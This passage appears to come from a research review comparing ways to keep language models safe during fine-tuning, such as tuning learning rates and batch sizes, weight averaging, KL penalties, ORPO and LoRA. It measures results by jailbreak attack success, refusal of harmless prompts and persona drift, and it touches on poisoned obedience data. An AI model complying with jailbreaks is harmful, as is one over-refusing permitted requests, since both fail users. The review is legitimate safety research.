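Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation while training every weight of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on the Dolly dataset. For Llama-2, they tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, batch sizes from 16 to 256 and accumulation over 1 to 20 batches. They gave slower settings more passes over the data to compensate. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation tended to reduce attack success at similar MT-Bench scores. MT-Bench tests instruction following, with GPT-4o grading the answers from 1 to 10.

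The table gives results for Llama-2 trained on Dolly. The last column is the score on complex harmless prompts, a rough check for over-refusal.

| Method | Attack success | MT-Bench | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 80.5% |
| Best settings found | 4.62% | 4.89 | 74.8% |
| Safety data mixed in | 4.81% | 4.30 | – |
| A-GEM | 0.58% | 3.81 | 67.6% |
| Penalty on squared weight changes | 14.42% | 3.81 | – |
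| LoRA | 3.72% | – | 73.3% |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 | 80.0% |

Better training settings cut the number of unsafe answers from 83 to 24 out of 520, about as much as mixing in safety data did. A study that compared the mixture only with the default run would have credited the safety data with a gain that better settings alone can provide. The comparison is also unfair to the mixture, which was not tested with the better settings.

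The effect on capability is less certain. Another table in the paper lists the default Dolly model with the same attack success rate of 15.96% but an MT-Bench score of 3.88, so differences of half a point may mean little. The attack success rates come from a keyword search that counts any response containing "Hello!" as safe, but an automated judge also found the tuned model safer, with an average harm score of 1.34 against 1.59 on a scale from 1 to 5.

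Tuning helped less with the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, where Llama-2's attack success rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. On the plain harmful requests, the rate fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. Both improvements are large, but a developer would hardly consider the problem solved at 18.3%.

### A puzzle about weight averaging

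Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model after update $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $\eta$ is 0.25 for the result in the table. With $\eta = 0.01$, attack success was 10.19% and the MT-Bench score was 4.00. Raising $\eta$ to 0.4 lowered attack success to 0% and the MT-Bench score to 3.29. The researchers' explanation is that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model.

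The formula doesn't support this explanation. At $\eta = 0.25$, the original weights' share of the average shrinks by a factor of four with each update and is below one in a million after ten. A pass over Dolly takes hundreds of updates, so the average should be almost identical to the latest weights and about as unsafe. The code may do something different, such as mixing the original weights back in at every step. In a separate test, the researchers mixed the original weights into the finished model, which lowered attack success while MT-Bench scores stayed fairly steady. That result is easier to understand, since an equal mixture halves the distance from the aligned model.

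### A low learning rate limits movement

Training settings matter when comparing constraints and penalties because they already limit how far the weights move. The AdamW optimiser typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so after $N$ updates at a learning rate of $a$, no weight should have moved much further than $aN$.

Dolly has about 14,400 examples. With a batch size of 16, one pass takes 900 updates, and at a learning rate of 0.00002 each weight can move by at most about 0.018. With a batch size of 256, one pass takes 57 updates and the maximum falls to about 0.0011. Even five passes with the larger batch allow less than a third of the movement that one pass with the smaller batch allows. This cap is in effect an alignment parameter constraint on each weight instead of on the overall distance, although nobody chose it with safety in mind.

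Adding a distance penalty to a run with a high learning rate may therefore do little more than compensate for that rate. A useful test would measure what the penalty adds when the learning rate is already well chosen. In the table, the penalty on weight changes barely helped and lowered the MT-Bench score, but the table includes only one penalty strength.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about forgetting in general. It compares two settings for training Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, averaging each over three seeds. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batch scored 1.03 points lower on the task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. The task has only 97 test examples, so the loss is equivalent to one example.

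Their preference for small batches seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found large ones safer. Both findings can hold if safety depends on how much the model's weights move in total. At a given learning rate, a larger batch means fewer updates per pass through the data, so the weights move less. At a very low rate, the model needs many updates to learn anything, and smaller batches allow more of them.

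Joshi and colleagues suggest two ways to choose among training settings. One adds the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities and picks the highest total, which is a fixed penalty with a coefficient of 1. The other picks the largest gain among the runs that forget no more than a stated amount, which is a constraint. This constraint is easy to enforce because the developer only has to discard finished runs that break it. For safety, the limit would need to apply to refusals directly, because the main measure averages nine abilities and only two of them concern safety. A model could lose 18 points on each of those two, and the average would fall by only four.

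### How training length changes the result

Longer training doesn't always make a model less safe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested models after each of five passes through the training data, safety generally worsened during the first two passes and then improved. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a developer who chose the most accurate version would also have avoided the worst of the damage. Kim and colleagues also found that attack success fell with more passes at a moderate learning rate, from 15.56% to 8.56%. At a higher rate, attack success stayed high throughout.

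The recovery may depend on the measure used. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues classed a smaller share of responses as harmful after the fifth training pass than after the first, but the share that complied with the request rose overall.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, report that safety deteriorates during long fine-tuning. They blame a conflict between the safety and task gradients. A lower learning rate would slow the deterioration but not remove the conflict. Guo and colleagues tested how much of the damage such conflict explains by choosing which 100 harmless examples a model trained on. For one safety-trained model, selecting examples with little gradient conflict reduced the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. Most of the damage therefore remained, which they attribute to general drift. A lower learning rate would limit such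 drift, but the experiment didn't vary the rate, so it doesn't test that remedy.

### Changing the objective instead of the settings

Vennemeyer and colleagues instead kept the settings fixed and changed the training objective. They used LoRA at rank 16, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 2, with training budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The tasks were maths, engineering, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. They tested five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters against five kinds of jailbreak, such as asking the model to play an unrestricted character.

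They tested four objectives besides plain fine-tuning and DPO. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates that behaviour with being asked for it. Conditional fine-tuning labels prompts with a control token, such as one for "safe". ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to the ordinary task loss, and the fourth objective adds a KL penalty. The table shows attack success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the jailbreaks and training budgets.

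| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

According to the abstract, ORPO and the KL penalty substantially reduce vulnerability at larger budgets. These averages don't support that for the KL penalty, which has the highest rate on maths. Outside maths, the differences are within the margins of error, which are nearly two points. Averaging over budgets can hide a difference that appears only late in training. But the researchers report that the objectives were about equally vulnerable at small budgets, so the KL runs must have been worse than plain fine-tuning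 at some larger budgets, at least against some jailbreaks.

The KL penalty was also very weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, a tenth of the smallest that Kaczér and colleagues tried, so a divergence of 5 would add only 0.005 to the loss. The paper's formula subtracts the divergence from the task loss, which would reward the model for moving away from its reference, but this is probably a misprint.

After fine-tuning on 800,000 tokens of maths, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. ORPO's attack success rate was therefore 0.6 percentage points lower, but its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. ORPO and DPO also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which plain fine-tuning did not use, although the researchers describe the data as fixed across objectives. ORPO's lower attack success rate may come from that extra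 safety data as much as from its objective.

The study's third measure was persona drift, a change in the character that a model's answers express. The researchers measured it with questions that test for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, plain fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting made answers typical of these traits more likely, while ORPO and the KL penalty caused no statistically significant change. Inoculation prompting did well on jailbreaks and accuracy, so testing only refusals would not have revealed its persona drift.

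Even the longest training run used only 800,000 tokens. If a maths problem and its solution take about 150 tokens, that covers some 5,300 problems, less than one pass over the 7,473 in GSM8K's training set. The rise in vulnerability may therefore be part of the early decline in safety that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw before safety recovered. However, they tested plain harmful prompts, not jailbreaks, and resistance to the two might not recover together.

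### Harmless data, poisoned data and newer models

The case for tuning the training settings is strongest when the data is harmless. A model can learn to solve maths problems without learning to answer harmful requests, so some settings may teach the maths without weakening refusals. But if the data contains harmful answers, making such answers more likely directly lowers the task loss. A lower learning rate slows this, but it also slows useful learning because the same rate applies to harmful and useful examples.

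Kim and colleagues trained on ten examples that teach a model to be absolutely obedient, none with explicitly harmful answers. Attack success was 45.77% with default settings and 0% with the best ones. However, a model that still refuses every harmful request may not have learned the obedience the data was meant to teach, so a developer can't rely on the same result when the model has to learn something useful from poisoned data. A restriction that treats harmful and ordinary prompts differently has a clearer purpose in that case.

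The newer studies support part of the claim on more recent models. Joshi and colleagues found settings that let Llama-3.1-8B learn new material with essentially no loss of earlier abilities, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found little lasting harm in 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 models. These models are small, however, and Vennemeyer and colleagues caution that their own figures may not carry over to frontier systems or to full fine-tuning.

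*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) studies the reverse case, adding refusals to reasoning models, which already work through problems at length before answering. LoRA made these models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, and a rank of 1 was enough. Changing which weights were trained therefore avoided much of the reasoning loss that full fine-tuning caused. This result does not show whether reasoning models keep their refusals while learning a new task.

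### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should start with a plain run whose learning rate, batch size and training length suit the task. Against such a baseline, SafeLoRA can do worse on both accuracy and safety. On a set of science questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Vishnubhotla and colleagues got 74.1% accuracy and 3.6% harmful responses from the most accurate plain LoRA settings, and 69.9% and 6.7% from the most accurate SafeLoRA version. SafeLoRA improved both measures on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and this result is more convincing because the baseline was tuned.

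For a fair comparison, researchers should vary the strength of every method, including the competing methods, which Entesari and Fazlyab ran only at their published settings. The best learning rate may also change with the strength, since a strong penalty can make a high rate safe. Testing four methods at five strengths, three learning rates and three seeds takes 180 runs. Joshi and colleagues reduce the computation by checking candidate settings on a small sample of earlier abilities and using the results to guide the search.

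Researchers should then compare the methods at equal safety. They could set a maximum attack success rate of, say, 5%, use one set of prompts to find each method's most accurate settings within that limit, and report accuracy and attack success rate on another set. The second set is needed because the best of many noisy runs usually looks better than it is. If a method can't reach 5% at any strength, they should report that too.

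Several seeds are necessary because two fine-tuning runs of the same method can differ by more than the methods do. Publishing each run's result would also make mistakes easier to find, such as whatever produced the identical figures for LwF on clean and poisoned data.

A comparison also has to measure general skills and over-refusal, for the tuned baseline as well as for the safety methods. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best settings lowered the score on harmless prompts by 5.7 points for Llama-2, 8.6 for Qwen2.5 and 5.2 for Phi-3, so some of the safety gained from tuning may have come from the models refusing more often.
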